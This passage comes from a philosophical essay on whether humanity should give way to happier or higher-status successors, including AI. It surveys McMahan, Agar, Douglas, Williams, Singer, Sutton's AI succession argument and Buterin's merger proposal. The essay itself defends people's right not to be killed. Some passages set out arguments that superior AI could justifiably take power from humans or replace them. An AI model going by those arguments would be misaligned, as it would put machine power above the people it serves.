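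The utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö describes a gentler version in a passage that Knutsson translates from Swedish. He says we should step down in favour of wiser and happier beings, first genetically improved ones and later artificial ones. He imagines a starry sky in which "each light that twinkles towards you is a blissful robot". This closely resembles Tsiolkovsky's universe, but without his belief that atoms can feel. As far as Knutsson knows, Tännsjö has never favoured killing anyone to bring about such a future.

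### Who would be the victim?

Many people think an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for somebody. On this view, painless killing is seriously wrong, because each of the 10 billion loses the rest of a life worth living. The successors' happiness can't make up for this, since they would have lost nothing if nobody had created them.

McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, explains why existing can't be better for a child than never existing. "Better for" compares two conditions of the same individual, and if the child had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse. Ingmar Persson disagrees and holds that people who never exist are worse off than if they had existed with good lives. Bykvist and Campbell, in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, reply that Persson's argument is invalid as it stands and has false premises.

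Taken strictly, the victim view gives no reason to object to creating 100 billion successors in constant agony, because if existing can't be better for someone than never existing, it can't be worse either. Most people who favor the view add that a miserable being counts as a victim once it exists, but they then have to explain why a happy being doesn't count as a beneficiary.

McMahan also gives an example that the victim view can't easily explain. A woman can have a child now who will have severe cognitive limitations, or wait a few months and have a different child without them. Neither child would be worse off for being born, yet most people think she has a strong reason to wait. McMahan concludes that we have some reason to prefer the better life even when nobody benefits from the choice. He leaves open whether we also have a reason to create a happy person rather than no one.

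His example suggests the best argument for peaceful succession. If the next generation will be either human children or successors with much better lives, the same reasoning favours the successors. They would take nobody's life, because the human children would never exist.

But the woman who waits still has a child, whereas people who make way for successors give up having children. If they do this unwillingly, they are victims too. Even if everyone agrees, the last generation may lose things that depend on a next one, such as a language or craft that only human children would have learned. The argument therefore works best for people who did not want children anyway, and that is unlikely to be everyone.

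Fedorov objects that killing the living or letting humanity die out would leave the duty to resurrect the dead unfulfilled. This objection doesn't depend on welfare, so he would give the same answer however well off humanity's successors were.

The successors might inherit the debt, however. If humans made them, then by Fedorov's reasoning humans would be their parents, and they would owe life to us and to all our ancestors. Successors who accepted this would have to resurrect every human, including any they had replaced. Fedorov would consider that future better than most, but it would still be wrong for them to kill the people to whom they owed life.

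### Would successors count for more?

A successor might also have a higher moral status, meaning it would count for more in its own right, however happy it was. Most people think a person has a higher status than a sheep. If a successor's status were as far above ours, it might be entitled to treat us as we treat sheep.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that there is a moral status higher than that of persons. He considers personhood a threshold. Anyone who can reason about what to do and answer for their conduct has reached it, and being better at these things does not raise their status further. A brilliant judge has no stronger right to life than a slow learner, so a mind far more brilliant than the judge's would not have a stronger right either.

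McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about minds that merely do what ours already do, but better. But he thinks that "supra-persons", who would exceed us by more than we exceed the cleverest animals, might have new kinds of abilities. They might, for example, feel another being's experiences directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view. If empathy matters to moral status, this ability could matter more. McMahan finds the belief that nobody could ever rank above us "too congenial to be true", though he admits that his speculations prove nothing.

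By his own figures, a higher status would justify little. He supposes that killing one innocent person is permissible only if it saves about 1,000 others from being wrongfully killed. If supra-persons had a higher status, saving only 950 or 900 of them might justify killing one of us, and it might take saving 1,100 or even 2,000 of us to justify killing one of them. In the replacement example there are just ten successors for each human, far fewer than 900, and they are not in danger because they do not exist yet.

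Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, thinks that higher beings could do much more to us. He compares moral status to classes at a Spanish school. Small differences in ability leave students in the same class, but a large difference moves them up. He grants that nobody can describe the class above ours, but argues that we should expect this, because anyone who fully understood the reasoning it requires would already belong to it. As evidence that it exists, he cites the three levels we already know, those of rocks, sentient animals and persons. Minds could improve without limit, so he thinks the levels probably do not stop with us.

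The list has only three cases, and persons drew it up. Each step also adds a new ability, since sheep, unlike rocks, can feel, and persons, unlike sheep, can answer for what they do. The list therefore gives some support to McMahan's idea of new abilities, but little to the idea that more of the same ability would be enough.

Agar concludes that creating these "post-persons" would be wrong. Humans sacrifice animals to gain benefits as well as to avert disasters. Researchers study Parkinson's disease in monkeys, for example, and nobody would treat a monkey before every human patient had been treated. Post-persons might use us in the same way. Agar assumes they would always act morally, so we could complain only about the people who created them. Since nobody is obliged to create post-persons, he thinks nobody should take the risk.

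Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, points out that humans often mistreat animals, while Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. The right comparison is therefore with a world where humans treat animals only as morality allows, and animals might be no worse off there than in a world without humans. Douglas also imagines an observer who can add people to a world that has only animals. Adding them would harm the animals, yet it does not seem clearly wrong. If so, the rich lives of post-persons might outweigh the harm to us.

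This is a strong reply to Agar, but everyone who reads the example belongs to the group that gained. Fedorov similarly complained that the people who judge progress are the ones who benefit from it. Douglas is also defending the creation of post-persons, and his example doesn't justify their killing the people already here. Nor do philosophers agree that enhanced beings would rank above us. In 2020 the philosopher Jesse Gray argued that radically enhanced beings would have a lower moral status than ours.

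### Loyalty to humanity

The English philosopher Bernard Williams questioned the idea of ranking ourselves against other beings. *A Sensible Speciesism* (Grau, 2016) explains and defends his posthumously published lecture "The Human Prejudice".

Williams observed that people treat the fact that someone is human as a reason to care about them. Critics such as Peter Singer call this a prejudice like racism, and would base our concern on abilities such as reason or self-awareness instead. Williams asked why those abilities matter. If they matter because we value them, then we also value being human. If they are simply better than, say, the remarkable abilities of insects, the critics have to explain by what standard, and Williams mocked the idea that our abilities are being "cheered on by the universe".

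Tsiolkovsky believed roughly that humans should give way to more perfect minds. He thought perfect beings were good for every atom, whatever humans valued. If atoms feel nothing, that standard fails, and "perfect" can only mean perfect in somebody's opinion.

Williams also attacked the model of an ideal observer who takes on everyone's experiences equally. He thought such an observer would find the suffering unbearable and want to "annihilate the planet". Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu object that the observer would feel the happiness too. Grau replies that no amount of happiness would keep it sane. Tsiolkovsky's atom resembles this observer, except that it lives every kind of life one after another, over endless time. It stays calm only because it feels one life at a time and forgets the rest.

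Williams then imagined aliens, wiser and better than we are, who conclude that removing our prejudices, or removing us, would improve the universe. He said the only question left would be "Which side are you on?" He suspected that people who care only about abilities would have to side with the aliens. Everyone else could resist out of loyalty to humanity, much as a people may defend its culture against a stronger one. He knew that such loyalty has often led to lies and violence, but he thought it was a real moral reason.

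Singer's answer was "I'm on the side that does what is right". He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would find that humans had to give way to avoid much greater misery and injustice, but if that ever happened, he thought they should accept the verdict. Savulescu allows people to resist out of self-interest, though he adds that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line. Grau objects that Williams was asking whether resistance could be morally right, which an appeal to self-interest does not answer. Another opponent, recalling the lecture in the memoir *Bernard Williams*, found it "a profound disappointment".

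Singer is right that loyalty has limits. If humans were tormenting trillions of innocent minds, being human would not excuse it. But the 10 billion people in the replacement example have done nothing wrong. They only turn resources into happiness less efficiently than someone else would, and their ordinary right not to be killed protects them without any appeal to loyalty. Loyalty matters more when humanity could end without harming anyone, because it still gives people a reason to continue the human line.

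Loyalty to humanity might one day include some artificial minds. Savulescu imagines discovering that half the people on Earth are made of silicon, and expects we would hardly mind. He takes this to show that species doesn't matter. Grau replies that we would still regard them as human, because the ordinary idea of a human being has little to do with genes. If he is right, we could see artificial people who had grown up among us as fellow humans, and we would not have to see their arrival as a defeat.

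### Succession arguments since 2023

Some AI researchers now defend succession openly. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and not fear it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he reasoned that nobody can decide on behalf of all humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will in time gain resources and power. He placed succession in a sequence from dust to stars, to life, and to things that living beings design.

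This resembles the cosmist premise that thought is a stage in the development of the universe, and Tsiolkovsky's belief that power comes with intelligence. But the forerunner Sutton quotes is the roboticist Hans Moravec, not Tsiolkovsky. Sutton's four reasons are all about capability. If they are correct, successors will probably take over, but it does not follow that those successors will be happy or have any right to do so. Sutton says that people can choose whether to regard such beings as their offspring or as strangers.

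Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, took the opposite side in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. He worries that even a friendly superintelligence would keep humans more or less as pets. He suggests that people merge with machines, starting with direct connections between brains and computers, so that humans keep making the decisions. His proposal is close to Vernadsky's hope that humanity would transform itself, though Buterin's examples come from Iain M. Banks's science fiction, not from the cosmists.

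### Changing instead of giving way

Vernadsky hoped that humanity would transform itself, which sounds much better than being replaced. How much better it would be depends partly on how much of each person would survive the change.

On McMahan's account of interests, how much someone has to gain from a future depends on how closely their mind is connected to the mind that will enjoy it. An animal would gain little, for its own sake, from acquiring a human-level mind, because so little of the animal would carry over. By the same reasoning, a person who turned overnight into a being as far above us as we are above animals might gain very little. Douglas suggests that people who became post-persons would benefit if they kept their identity, but on McMahan's view they would also need memories and concerns to connect the two minds.

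Gradual transformation can lead to the same kind of future as replacement without wronging anybody along the way. Suppose, very roughly, that a person keeps 99% of their mental life from one year to the next. After a century about 37% of the original remains, and after five centuries less than 1%, so the final mind is practically a stranger to the first. But nobody died, and at every stage the person had good reason to look forward to the next year and could have stopped changing.

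Fedorov could have accepted this much, because he wanted science to rebuild the human body too. He would have objected only if people, including the dead, were left out.

Some living people would probably be left behind too. Those who refused the changes might no longer be able to earn a living or influence decisions, and they would be slowly replaced rather than transformed. Vernadsky's belief in the equality of all people is a good reason to protect them, but he wrote about humanity as a whole and said little about what one person could lose. His scientific methods would not detect the loss either, because a geochemist who measured only how much metal and carbon was moving could get the same readings from a planet of transformed people as from one of machines that felt nothing.
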